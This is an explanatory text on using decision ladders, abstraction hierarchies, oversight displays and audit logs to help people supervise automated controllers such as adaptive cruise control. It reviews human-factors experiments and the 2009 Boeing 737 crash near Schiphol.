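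People rarely go through every step of the decision ladder. Rasmussen developed it after recording experienced power station workers as they talked through their tasks. They said little about planning or alternatives and seemed to know at once what was going on. They reasoned in detail mostly when a task was unfamiliar. The ladder therefore has shortcuts. *Using the Decision Ladder to Understand Human Decision-Making Processes* distinguishes a leap, which joins two states of knowledge, from a shunt, which joins an activity to a state of knowledge. A driver who recognises a traffic jam and immediately knows to brake has made a leap.

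Cruise control can interfere with the driver's shortcut from seeing the gap close to braking. If the controller is watching the gap, the driver may not be, and then never reaches the state of knowledge that would have triggered the braking. The analyst should look for shortcuts that start from a task the controller has taken over, because the driver may need an alert to replace what they would have noticed themselves.

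The basic ladder shows what has to be done but not who does it, so the analyst has to mark each step with the person or controller responsible. Scott and Cummings (2006), in *Cognitive Task Analysis for the LCS Operator*, did something similar for a naval operator who would control four unmanned underwater vehicles with the help of an unmanned aircraft. They drew each of their main ladders in three versions: a plain one, one with the display requirements for each step, and one with possible levels of automation. The ladders confirmed requirements from the rest of their analysis and added several more, including visual or audible alerts when something goes wrong, which a hierarchy is unlikely to yield because it leaves out events.

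For a car closing on a slower vehicle, the marked ladder might look like this.

| Step | While the controller can cope | When its authority runs out | What the driver needs then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Controller | Controller alerts driver | An alert when remaining authority falls below zero |
| Observe | Controller | Driver | Which object the car is following |
| Identify the state | Controller | Driver | How much harder the car has to brake |
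| Weigh options and choose a goal | Designers, in advance | Driver | Whether the next lane is clear |
| Plan and act | Controller | Driver | Whether the controller is still braking |

The controller does not evaluate options while the car is moving, because its designers chose the goal when they wrote the control rule. When the controller reaches the limit of its authority, the driver must evaluate the options in very little time and also take over all the other steps.

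Suppose a car cuts in 40 metres ahead at a closing speed of 15 m/s. The controller brakes at 3.0 m/s² after half a second, so it needs 45 metres to match the car's speed. Its braking reduces the closing speed, but it does not have enough authority to prevent a collision.

| Driver's braking takes effect after | Distance left | Closing speed | Deceleration required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 19 m | 12 m/s | 3.8 m/s² |
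| 3.5 seconds | 1 m | 6 m/s | 18 m/s² |

On a dry road, an ordinary car can easily brake at 3.8 m/s², but not at 18 m/s². If the driver does nothing, the cars collide after about 3.7 seconds at a closing speed of roughly 20 km/h. The alert therefore has to come as soon as the remaining authority falls below zero. By the time the driver can see that the braking is too weak, most of the useful time will have gone.

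Experiments are needed to establish whether real drivers can respond in time. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published a study suggesting that drivers can take control effectively when warned that the controller's braking authority has been exceeded, although several earlier studies had suggested otherwise. Drivers given one combination of warnings, which used lights, sound, seat vibration and a pulse of the brakes, reacted more slowly in severe braking than drivers without cruise control. The researchers called for more work on the conditions under which drivers can successfully intervene. Until someone has tested a particular car, the times in its ladder are assumptions, and the analyst should label them as such.

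Ladders are also harder to draw for a controller that nobody has used yet. Elix and Naikar (2008) note that analysts had mainly used ladders to model existing systems, where they could watch and question the people doing the work. When a team set out to model a future airborne early warning aircraft for Australia, nobody had defined a strategy for doing so. A design team can start by guessing the drivers' steps but should replace the guesses once it has put drivers in a simulator.

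### Missing and faulty sensors

If a requirement is marked "missing", the team can add a sensor, find a calculation that gives nearly the same answer, restrict where people may use the controller, or accept the gap and tell the operator about it. In a plant, a person can sometimes take the place of a sensor. In an example from Bullemer and colleagues, when operators switch from one chemical reactor to another, the console operator watches the reactor's temperatures while a colleague outside checks the vents. The colleague is then the source of information about the vents, so the console operator also needs a way to talk to them.

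Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson studied sensors more closely than most researchers who used the hierarchy. *Work Domain Analysis of a Pasteurization Plant* presents a detailed hierarchy of the plant and uses it to examine what happens to an operator's information when important variables are unreliable, faulty or impossible to measure. Reising and Sanderson argued that engineers should choose sensors to meet the operator's needs, whereas designers usually have to display whatever the available sensors provide. *Work domain analysis and sensors I* (Reising and Sanderson, 2002) develops the principles further with a simple example. Reising's earlier doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, covers the same subject.

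In an experiment on failure diagnosis, operators used either an ecological display, which includes higher-level relations such as balances, or a conventional piping and instrumentation diagram. The researchers also varied the instrumentation between full (as good as the task could need) and minimal (only just adequate). Operators diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and full instrumentation. With minimal instrumentation, performance fell much more sharply for the ecological display than for the conventional diagram. It was then slightly worse with the ecological display, though the difference was not statistically significant.

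The advantage of deriving higher-level requirements therefore depends on the sensors beneath them. A register with many derivable rows can look complete even though most of those rows rely on one instrument. In the cruise control register, the safe gap, the gap in seconds and the remaining authority all use the radar's distance. Suppose the radar overstates distance by 20% but measures closing speed correctly. When the lorry is 40 metres away, the radar reports 48. The calculated remaining authority is then about 0.2 m/s², but the true figure is about −0.5. The driver would see a small margin that doesn't exist, and the errors in the other two values would also make the situation look safer than it is.

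The links can help to catch such a fault. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the distance should shrink by 15 metres every second while neither vehicle changes speed. A radar that reads 20% too long would show it shrinking by 18 metres, which contradicts the radar's own speed measurement. The check would miss a constant error, because a radar that always read eight metres too long would still show the distance shrinking by 15 metres a second. Only an independent measurement of distance, perhaps from a camera, could reveal that error.

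The analyst should therefore add a column to the register that lists the sensors each derived value depends on. If the same sensor appears in most rows, a second way of measuring its variable may be more useful than any addition to the display.

Some evidence suggests that operators can use the links to detect faults themselves. Bijsterbosch (2015), in *Ecological interface design*, asked sixteen people to control simulated air traffic with a decision aid that sometimes received wrong sensor data. They detected failures better when the display made the means-ends relations explicit, especially in complex traffic. They also took longer to respond to the system's advice, apparently because they were checking it. An air traffic controller may have time to do this, but a driver 40 metres behind a slow car does not, so the car's software should check the radar and report only the result.

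Checks on known relations don't cover every way a system can fail. Bullemer and colleagues warn that a work domain analysis gives no insight into how a process might behave under failure modes, and note that experienced operators develop rules of thumb for the likely failures. Analysts can learn these rules by interviewing operators. A test driver may know that slush on the badge makes the radar lose vehicles at long range before its self-test reports anything. The analyst can then lower the trusted range in the register for those conditions.

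### Ranking the requirements

A full register for the cruise control would need a row for every item and link, so it would start with at least 26 rows. A driver can't follow 26 values, and a manufacturer won't pay for sensors to supply all the missing ones.

*Defining sensing requirements*, the University of York's guidance on sensors for autonomous systems, recommends starting from a critical items list, which covers the parts whose failure could stop a system from working as intended and the safety functions associated with them. Engineers usually compile the list with a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they work out how each component could fail and what would follow. The analyst can then use the list to move requirements for information that would reveal a dangerous failure to the top of the register.

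For live oversight, the analyst can then shorten the list with four questions.

1. Could someone be hurt if the operator didn't know this value?
2. Can the operator do anything about it?
3. Is there enough time to do it?
4. Does another value on the list already convey it?

The remaining braking authority passes all four tests if the alert comes early enough. The identity of the tracked object also passes, because a driver who sees that the car is tracking a gantry can press the accelerator. The radar's aim fails the second test while the car is moving, so it belongs on the garage's checklist, and the driver needs a warning only if the misalignment is severe enough to require switching the system off. The gap in seconds matters for ordinary following, but the remaining braking authority can replace it when the car is closing fast.

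A row unsuitable for the dashboard may still belong in the log, so the analyst should keep every row in the register and mark whether it is for the driver, the garage, the auditor or several of them.

A ranking based on a list of failures is seriously biased towards dangers that someone has already thought of, whereas Rasmussen's group developed the hierarchy for dangers that nobody had anticipated. The team can correct for this by keeping at least one requirement for each functional purpose, however low it ranks. For example, if the share of time spent too close to other vehicles rises from 4% to 9% in a month, something is wrong with the cruise control or the way people are using it, even if no entry on the critical items list explains why.

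## Displays for live oversight and what experiments found

A driver on the road can use only two or three of the requirements in the cruise control's register, so the designer has to decide how to show those few and how an operator with more time can get to the rest. Ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen set out in 1992 for process plants, is the method most closely tied to the abstraction hierarchy. The designer uses the hierarchy to decide what belongs on the display and how to arrange it, then draws the limits and relations so that people can see them without calculating them.

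The method is meant to support what Rasmussen called skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. A driver who eases off the accelerator as a shape on the dashboard grows is using a skill, while one who has learned to brake whenever a bar turns red is following a rule. Drivers turn to knowledge-based behaviour when the car does something they have never seen before and they have to reason about it. The links in the hierarchy should help with that reasoning.

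### From requirements to a display

A designer can apply the method to an automated controller by following three rules.

1. Show each variable against its limit. A reading of 2.1 m/s² means little to a driver, but a bar filled to 2.1 out of 3.0 shows that the controller has already used 70% of its braking.
2. Keep the means-ends links visible. If the gap, the braking that restores it and the object the car is following appear together, the driver can see at once why the car is slowing.
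3. Let the operator move up and down between levels.

The third rule suits a control room better than a moving car. For cruise control, the designer might divide the information as follows.

| Requirement | On the road | When parked |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining braking authority | A bar that shrinks towards zero, with an alert at zero | The braking limit, the software version and the calculation |
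| Object the car is following | An outline around that object in a picture of the road | The radar and tracking readings for it |
| Mode | A symbol | The condition that selected the mode |
| Radar signal quality | Colours that fade as the signal weakens | Self-test results |

Without the outline, the display would show the same short gap and firm braking for a gantry as for a real lorry.

### A display of the cruise control's limits

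Seppelt and Lee built and tested a display of this kind. It combined three variables into one yellow shape on a seven-inch dashboard screen.

| Feature of the shape | Variable | Change the driver sees |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical position | Gap in seconds | Sinks as the gap shortens |
| Height | Inverse of the time to collision | Grows as a collision gets nearer |
| Width | Difference in speed | Grows as the car closes faster |

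While the car is closing on the vehicle ahead, the shape is a triangle like a yield sign. If the vehicle ahead pulls away, it becomes a trapezoid. Dashed lines mark a gap of about 1.5 seconds and the point where the controller reaches its braking limit of 0.28 g, or about 2.7 m/s².

The area of this triangle happens to represent the quantity the driver most needs, the required deceleration. If the closing speed is w and the distance is d, the width represents w and the height represents w/d. On linear scales, the area is then proportional to w²/(2d), which is the required deceleration, so a larger triangle means harder braking. A fixed line can only approximate the deceleration limit, because the required deceleration depends on both width and height. As an illustration, suppose the limit is 3.0 m/s² and the designer draws the line at the correct height for a closing speed of 15 m/s. At 5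 m/s, the triangle would reach that line when the car needed only 1.0 m/s².

The display also shows when the radar is working poorly. The yellow fades to grey as rain gets heavier. If the rain blocks the signal, the shape freezes, then jumps to its new position when the signal returns.

Twenty-four drivers aged 25 to 40 tried the system in a simulator. Each made four 20-minute drives, two under manual control and two with cruise control available. In heavy traffic the vehicle ahead sometimes braked harder than the controller could, and in rain the radar cut out. In traffic, drivers with the display relied on the controller more appropriately than drivers without it, and switched it off before it failed. Drivers with the display also braked faster and more consistently when the controller exceeded its limit, and had no collisions.

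Seppelt and Lee suggest that informing drivers may work better than warning them. Their experiment can't show whether this is true, because it only compared the display with no display. In summarizing their results, they also say that the display improved reliance in traffic, but they mention no such gain in rain, when the radar was unreliable. The drivers could earn a bonus of up to five dollars for holding a steady gap, which gave them a reason to watch the screen. Commuters may look at it much less after a few uneventful months of ownership.

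Some designers prefer to show information only when the automation fails, because a continuous display may distract the driver. Seppelt and Lee argue that drivers who see the controller's ordinary behaviour learn what to expect and so notice problems sooner. An unobtrusive bar with an alert when it reaches zero would give some of the benefits of both approaches.

### What visible links add

Ecological displays usually differ from conventional ones in both information and graphics, so comparing them can't show which caused a difference in results. Ham and Yoon (2001), in *Design of Information Content and Layout for Process Control*, kept the graphics plain to isolate the effect of the information. Their participants operated a simulation of a nuclear plant's secondary cooling system, which turns heat from the reactor into steam and electricity.

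All three displays showed the physical functions, such as the state of each valve, and the general functions, such as the flow through it. The first showed only these. The second added the abstract functions, which here were mass and energy balances. For example, a sign showed whether the flow into a steam generator was equal to, greater than or less than the flow out. The third showed the same balances but grouped each one with the flows and levels that determined it, so that the layout showed the means-ends links.

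In the first experiment, twelve undergraduates diagnosed nine unfamiliar faults, with four using each of the three displays. Average diagnosis time was 220 seconds with the basic display, 140 with the balances and 126 with the grouped balances, but people varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Of six measures, only the number of warning alarms differed significantly.

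In the second, harder experiment, fifteen graduate students had to bring the plant to several targets at once and keep it there, then cope with a fault that appeared at an unpredictable moment. Ham and Yoon also redesigned the grouped display to make the links more explicit.

| Average per problem | Basic display | Balances added | Balances grouped by link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from targets before the fault | 324 | 310 | 271 |
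| Deviation from targets after the fault | 394 | 210 | 59 |
| Alarms for exceeding a limit | 89 | 44 | 25 |
| Automatic recoveries from an unsafe state | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Before the fault, the displays made no significant difference. Afterwards, people with the grouped display kept the plant far closer to its targets, and they diagnosed the fault faster than people who had the same information in a different layout. This fairly directly supports keeping the links visible, although only five people used each display. The participants were also running the plant themselves, so the result doesn't show how well the links would help someone supervise a controller.

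In an earlier experiment by Ham and Yoon, adding the general functions to a display of physical functions helped people more than adding the balances did. One explanation is that the display with the balances lacked the level connecting them to the physical functions. A cruise control display would have the same fault if it showed "gap unsafe" and the radar's raw distances but omitted the object the car was following.

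The air traffic experiment mentioned earlier comes from a 2017 paper led by Clark Borst, with Bijsterbosch among the co-authors. Automation gave participants advice, and explicit links helped them detect faulty data but slowed their responses. The sixteen participants were students and staff at Delft University of Technology, and none were professional controllers. When they selected an aircraft, a diagram showed which speeds and headings would bring it too close to another aircraft, with each nearby aircraft drawn as a triangle to avoid.

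The triangles relied on positions broadcast by the aircraft, and some of these positions were wrong. A wrong position shifts a triangle and can open a gap between two triangles that looks safe but leads to a conflict. In the explicit version of the display, participants could click on a triangle to highlight its aircraft, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle, which could let them notice that the two didn't line up.

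The links also appeared to make participants more likely to take over from the automation, whether or not the data were faulty. A driver who takes over from a working cruise control loses very little, but an air traffic controller who keeps overriding sound advice may lose most of its benefit. A team testing a display should therefore count unnecessary interventions as well as missed faults.

Operators may also need different layouts for detecting a fault and diagnosing it. The Delft researchers cite an experiment by Burns in which people detected faults fastest with the least integrated display, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated one. A simple alert that leads to an integrated display could serve both tasks.

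The benefit may not carry over to other equipment. In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control*, sixteen students learned either with an ecological display or by instruction, and all finished on a conventional radar screen, where the two groups performed about equally well. The researchers observed that students trained on the ecological display tended to reflect more before acting, which delayed them but occasionally helped them solve an unfamiliar conflict.

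### Transparency displays based on other models

Designers of many recent displays start from transparency instead of an abstraction hierarchy. Transparency means that an operator should be able to see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. The most common guide is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) summarises the model's three levels, and the table adds an example from cruise control.

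| Level | Content | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose and intention | Keeping 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead |
| 2 | Reasoning | Braking because that vehicle is 30 metres away |
| 3 | Projected outcome | Gap restored in about eight seconds |

These levels describe how the controller represents its own decision. If the controller mistakes a gantry for a vehicle, the three entries will be consistent with one another but all wrong. An abstraction hierarchy also covers the process outside the controller, so an analyst who works through it will find that the driver needs a way to check what the object is. A designer could add the same check to a display based on the three levels, but would have to think of it independently.

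van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed experiments on transparency. From 1,714 search results they kept 17 studies, eight of which used the three-level model. Each compared a less transparent design with a more transparent one. Overall, the results favoured transparency, but they varied with what the operator had to do.

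| Operator's task | Studies | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions with no added workload; mixed effects on response time |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Moderately better awareness and performance; workload usually lower |
| Monitor only | 6 | Unclear, partly because few studies measured performance |

Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency increased workload. However, 12 used students or other people without expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. More than half of the studies were military, often involving uninhabited vehicles.

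Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) are an exception, because they tested licensed nuclear operators in a simulated control room. The review describes their three experiments.

| Experiment | Transparent design | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic activity shown beside each component, with detailed displays for controllers and programs | Lower workload, faster responses and better detection of deviations; no change in situation awareness |
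| 2 | Spoken and visual messages about the automation, including what had failed and why | The same gains, and better situation awareness |
| 3 | Separate displays for an automated agent that started up the whole plant | No change in awareness, workload or success at the task; operators detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks |

The third experiment gives strong reason for caution about adding a screen about the controller to an existing control room. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not follow both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This would fit Ham and Yoon's finding that layout matters as much as content. But the third experiment also used much more capable automation than the other two, so either the separate displays or the automation could explain the result.

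### When the advice is wrong

An overseer is needed mainly when the controller is wrong, which is also when the case for transparency is weakest. Tatasciore and colleagues asked students to choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 150 missions. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 80% of the time. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The high-transparency display added which vehicle the program rated better on each of these, and a chart of the factors it had used. If the program had left out rain, for example, the symbol for rain was on the map but missing from the chart, so a careful participant could catch the mistake.

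The 73 students in the first experiment accepted 92% of the correct recommendations with the high-transparency display and 88% with the low-transparency display. They were no better at rejecting incorrect recommendations with the high-transparency display, and became more inclined to agree with the program in general. In a second experiment, 88 students also accepted more correct advice with the high-transparency display and reached correct decisions faster, but again rejected no more of the incorrect advice.

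Some of these results were null, so Tatasciore and colleagues pooled them with four of their earlier experiments on the same kind of task. Across all six experiments, transparency improved overall accuracy, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. It did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the advice. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite studies in which people with more transparent displays rejected wrong advice less often than people with less transparent ones.

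Overall accuracy can hide this. Researchers often separate a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general tendency to agree. Let H be the share of correct advice they accept and F the share of incorrect advice they accept. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures how well they discriminate, and

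c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

measures their bias, with lower values meaning that they agree more readily. The table uses the acceptance rates from the first experiment for correct advice, but the rates for incorrect advice are illustrative.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (H) | 88% | 92% |
| Incorrect advice accepted (F) | 20% | 24% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.0 | 2.1 |
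| Bias (c) | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| Right decisions in 1,000 missions | 864 | 888 |
| Incorrect advice accepted in 1,000 missions | 40 | 48 |

The more transparent display looks better on both d′ and the number of right decisions, although its users accepted eight more of the program's mistakes. If accepting a mistake does far more harm than a needless rejection, as it often does in safety work, the less transparent display would be the better choice. Anyone evaluating a display for oversight should report the two acceptance rates separately.

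Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that people would study the extra information more carefully if they had asked for it. When the students could choose for each mission, they selected the high-transparency display only 39% of the time in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and their decisions were no more accurate. They selected it more often for missions they thought difficult, but labelling a mission high-risk made no significant difference. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never opened it. Operators should be able to move between levels, but many won't, so any link they need to catch a dangerous fault has to be on the main screen.

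Another option is to give people the information without the advice, so they have to decide for themselves. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students on a similar task. Each student did half the missions with recommendations and half without. They saw no additional information, a medium amount (the program's final scores for each vehicle) or a high amount (the scores and how the program had calculated them).

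| Additional information | Time for a correct decision | Workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds | 51 |
| Medium | 19.9 seconds | 59 |
| High | 15.7 seconds | 53 |

The high amount took less time to use than the medium amount, probably because simple symbols showed where each score came from. A designer who saves space by leaving out the reasons may therefore make the display slower to use.

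Recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89%. Students were slightly better at noticing when the program's information was wrong if they had no recommendations (94% versus 93%), which suggests that they examined it a little more closely. The additional information significantly improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. But its effect did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so this is weak evidence that information is useless without advice.

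These findings apply most directly to systems like basket trading, where a person approves each proposal. Cruise control acts first, and the driver intervenes afterwards. A driver who sees a convincing reason for the braking may still accept the braking too readily, but these experiments did not test that.

### What the results support

For controllers supervised in real time, the evidence reasonably supports showing limits continuously and grouping linked items on the display the operator already uses. The benefit seems greatest after something has gone wrong, as it was for Ham and Yoon's students. An extra screen is riskier, and a good explanation can make people more willing to accept a bad decision. A manufacturer should therefore test its display with a controller that sometimes makes errors a driver could detect and sometimes makes correct decisions that look wrong.

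None of these experiments compared a display derived from an abstraction hierarchy with one derived from the three-level model. They also tested the two kinds of display on different tasks. Ham and Yoon's participants looked for faulty equipment, while Tatasciore's judged recommendations, so the results don't show that either method is better at exposing errors.

The experiments can't show whether a hierarchy helps an auditor after the event. Every participant worked on a running system, usually for seconds or minutes at a time, and nobody had to reconstruct an old decision from a stored record. Knowing the outcome also changes the task, because an investigator who knows that the car hit a lorry will look at the tracking data with the lorry in mind.

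Ham and Yoon's simulator logged every control action, system variable and alarm, as well as the time between actions. They still filmed the participants and the displays so that they could interpret the log correctly. This hints that an outside auditor with only a log of commands would probably need such help even more than the researchers who had built the simulator.

### Time, practice and authority

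The 2025 experiments also show that an overseer needs more than information, most obviously time. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier studies transparency did not offset the harm from high time pressure or competing tasks. Even in Gegoff's simple choice between two vehicles, students with additional information took about 18 seconds to decide correctly. At that rate, one person working without a break could check 200 decisions an hour. If a controller made 1,000 an hour, the operator would have to leave four out of five unchecked, and a better display would not reduce that share much.

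People also need practice with the display. In Tatasciore's second experiment, students who used the high-transparency display for their first 50 missions did no better than those who started with the low-transparency one. In the last 50 missions, students using the high-transparency display discriminated better and decided faster than those using the low-transparency one. A company that measures a new display's effect in its first week may therefore see no benefit. Drivers who get a new display through an overnight update have no training period.

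The students found out after every mission whether the program had been right, which may have helped them learn. Gegoff and colleagues caution that people in real operations may not get this information immediately, if at all. A driver who overrides the cruise control rarely learns whether it was about to brake for a real hazard. Operators of plants and trading systems could get some of this feedback later from the audit log, if someone reviewed their interventions with them.

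Finally, an overseer needs the authority to act on what the display shows. The students had this authority, since they could reject any recommendation. An operator who can only watch the automation may understand a fault and still be unable to prevent its consequences.

Authority also depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. In the Delft experiment, participants could take manual control of an aircraft only once the automation had issued advice about it. They then had 30 seconds to accept or reject the advice before the automation carried it out, so an operator who was still checking when the time ran out had in effect accepted it. A designer could instead have the automation wait for approval, but this would be dangerous if two aircraft were converging. Neither 2025 study varied the operator's authority, so they can't show which default leads to fewer accidents. If a display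 showed the trader supervising the trend-following algorithm a flaw in its buying criterion, the trader could respond only by stopping trading altogether.

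## Designing audit logs from the hierarchy

An auditor who arrives after the event has only what somebody chose to record. The reasoning that derives a display from the hierarchy can also help decide what a log should store, but this use is inferred from the work on displays and has much less evidence behind it. A well-documented accident can at least show which records investigators needed and which were missing.

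### The crash near Amsterdam

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Schiphol airport. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the final report on the accident, attributes the aircraft's loss of speed to a false height reading whose effects the crew failed to notice.

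The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal's reflection from the ground. The left one supplied the captain's display and the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. The right one supplied the first officer's display and the right autopilot, which was flying the approach. The left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and marked the reading usable. The autothrottle switches to the right altimeter only if the left one marks its reading unusable, so it kept using −8 feet.

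Just before a normal touchdown, the autothrottle enters a mode called "retard flare" and closes the throttles. It does so when four conditions hold.

1. The radio height is below 27 feet.
2. The flaps are beyond 12.5 degrees.
3. The autothrottle is controlling speed.
4. The aircraft is not holding a selected altitude, or climbing or descending to one.

The false reading met the first condition while the aircraft was still at 2,000 feet. The crew met the last one by selecting a steady rate of descent.

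| Time | Height | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 ft | 175 knots | Aircraft lines up with the runway, above the normal descent path |
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 ft | 168 knots | Crew starts the descent; autothrottle closes the throttles |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 ft | 169 knots | Aircraft reaches the descent path |
| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | 144 knots | Speed starts to fall below the value the crew selected |
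| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | 107 knots | Control columns shake to warn of a stall |
| 10:25:56 | About 350 ft | | Throttles fully forward |
| 10:26:02 | | | Flight data recorder stops |

Closed throttles looked normal at first, because an aircraft above its descent path has to lose both height and speed. The Dutch Safety Board counted about 100 seconds between the start of the descent and the stall warning. The crew's plan required low thrust for the first 75 seconds. The right autopilot had the correct height and kept following the descent path, raising the nose to maintain lift as the speed fell.

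When the stall warning began, the first officer pushed the throttles forward. The captain then took over the controls, which probably interrupted him, and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back. Simulator tests showed that a crew using the normal technique could recover up to about five seconds after the warning started, but the throttles took nine seconds to reach full thrust.

### The link the crew lacked

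The crew had several signs of trouble. The captain's display read −8 feet, and a landing gear warning sounded repeatedly. The second autopilot would not engage, and the captain's steering cues disappeared from his display. About 70 seconds before the stall warning, the safety pilot, who was there to observe a training flight, reported a radio altimeter failure, and the captain acknowledged it. But only the word "RETARD" on both pilots' displays concerned the autothrottle's mode.

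The crew therefore knew that an altimeter was faulty and could have seen that the autothrottle had changed mode, but had no information connecting the two. According to their manuals, when the first officer was flying, the right altimeter supplied data to the computer that controlled the flight path, so a pilot could reasonably infer that a fault in the left one didn't matter. The Dutch Safety Board calls the autothrottle's dependence on the left altimeter a relic of the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's instruments.

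The facts can be placed in a hierarchy of the autothrottle as follows. (The investigators did not arrange them this way.)

| Level | Item | What happened | On the flight data recorder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Hold the selected speed, then reduce thrust for landing | 144 knots selected; speed fell to 107 | Yes, both speeds |
| Abstract function | Thrust must balance drag if the aircraft is to keep its speed on the descent path | Too little thrust, so the aircraft kept to the path by losing speed | Can be worked out from thrust, speed and pitch |
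| Generalized function | Establish whether the aircraft is about to land | Landing mode at 2,000 feet | Yes, the mode |
| Physical function | Left altimeter supplies the height and marks whether it is usable | −8 feet, marked usable | Height yes, mark no |
| Physical form | Left altimeter's computer, antennas and cables | Investigators found no single cause of the false reading | No |

The missing link runs from the fourth row to the third, where the left altimeter's height reading helps determine whether the aircraft is landing. With that link, a pilot who knew the altimeter was faulty could have predicted that the autothrottle might close the throttles too early.

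Boeing knew of the connection by 2004, when it added a warning to a guide that crews consult before departure, telling them not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for landing if a radio altimeter was out of order. That year it also reviewed two flights on which a negative height had triggered the landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and concluded that pilots would have enough warning to intervene. After the crash, Boeing argued against an in-flight checklist because a checklist has to start from a failure the crew can readily identify, and this one produced no alert. The Dutch Safety Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place, but thought Boeing should have told pilots in a bulletin.

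Knowing the link might not have saved the aircraft. The crew could see the speed falling even without knowing why, and an amber box flashed around the speed display for nine seconds before the stall warning. They were also still working through the landing checklist below 1,000 feet, where the airline's procedures required them to abandon the approach.

### What the investigators recovered

The flight data recorder held about 1,100 parameters covering 25 hours of flight, including both radio heights, the autothrottle mode, the throttle positions and the pilots' control column movements. It did not store the mark that accompanied each height. Investigators needed that mark to establish whether the autothrottle had followed its design or had used a reading it should have rejected.

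They found out with a bench test, in which they connected an autothrottle and flight control computers to a simulator and supplied a false height under conditions like those of the accident. The autothrottle entered the landing mode when they marked the height as usable, but nothing happened when they marked it as too weak to process. The altimeter must therefore have marked at least some of its negative readings as usable. Logging that mark would have settled the question, and an analyst working from the hierarchy would have had a reason to include it before the accident, since the link between altimeter and autothrottle depends on it.

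The autothrottle's error memory contained nothing relevant to the accident. The autothrottle had received a reading marked as usable and had responded as its designers intended, so there was no error to record. The left altimeter's computer passed its self-test after the crash.

The data also did not establish which pilot had moved the speed brake lever, or what height the captain's display had shown during part of the descent. The altimeter computers had logged errors over some 2,000 flights, but their memories did not record which of those flights were on this aircraft. Air traffic control's transcript used a different time source from the aircraft's recorders, and the two disagreed in places.

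Better records would not have explained everything. In one test, engineers reduced the insulation between two antennas until the system gave a reading of −8 feet and marked it as usable. The crash had damaged too many of the original parts for them to show that the false reading on the flight had the same cause.

### The fields of the log

An audit log can follow the hierarchy from purpose to parts, with extra fields for the operator and for versions. The item codes below refer to the cruise control hierarchy.

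| Field | Hierarchy items | Comparable record after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes and limits in force | FP1, FP2, AF1, AF2 | Selected speed stored |
| Active mode and rule | GF3, PF3 | Mode stored; rule available from the design |
| Inputs used and rejected, with the reason for each | PF1, PF2, GF1 | Heights stored; mark missing |
| Command | PF3 | Throttle positions stored |
| Result | GF2, AF1, AF2 | Thrust and speed stored |
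| Operator's actions, and what the display showed | Links to the hierarchy of the car in traffic | Partly stored |
| Versions and serial numbers | F1, F2 | Altimeter memories did not identify the aircraft |

The third field is the easiest to leave out because a programmer may see little reason to store a value that the controller ignored, but an auditor often needs to know what else was available. For the autothrottle, an entry might read "left height −8 feet, used because marked usable; right height 1,950 feet, not used because the left was usable" (the right height is illustrative). The entry would show an auditor both the false height and the rule that led the controller to use it.

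Software versions matter because different versions can respond differently to the same input. The 737 fleet had eight certified versions of the relevant control software, from two manufacturers. In the Dutch Safety Board's tests, one manufacturer's autothrottle ignored height readings marked as too weak to process, as designed, while the other's used them to enter the landing mode, contrary to its design. Turkish Airlines flew aircraft with both, and its maintenance staff said they did not know the difference between the two series it had bought.

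The log should also identify the version of the hierarchy. Item codes such as PF2 are ambiguous without it, because an engineer may later divide PF2 into two items. If a test shows that a link in an old version was wrong, the team can search for every past finding that relied on that link.

Amelink concluded from his case studies that an abstraction hierarchy can organise knowledge about a system but cannot contain it. A log that refers to the hierarchy has the same limitation. An entry recording that rule R2 was active is useful only if the auditor can look up what R2 was on that date, so the manufacturer has to keep old rules as carefully as old data.

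The requirements register already lists the variables, limits and sources for most of these fields. For each link, the log needs the values at both ends, with times from one clock. It should generally store raw readings, because an auditor can recalculate a gap from distance and speed but can't recover the distance from the gap alone. But if the controller acts on a value it calculated, the log needs that value too, because the auditor's own calculation may be correct where the controller's was wrong.

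### A short log for adaptive cruise control

The log below covers a gantry's braking, and all its figures are illustrative. Some entries change rarely, so the controller stores them once at the start of a trip and again whenever they change.

| Trip record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Control software 4.2, hierarchy 7 |
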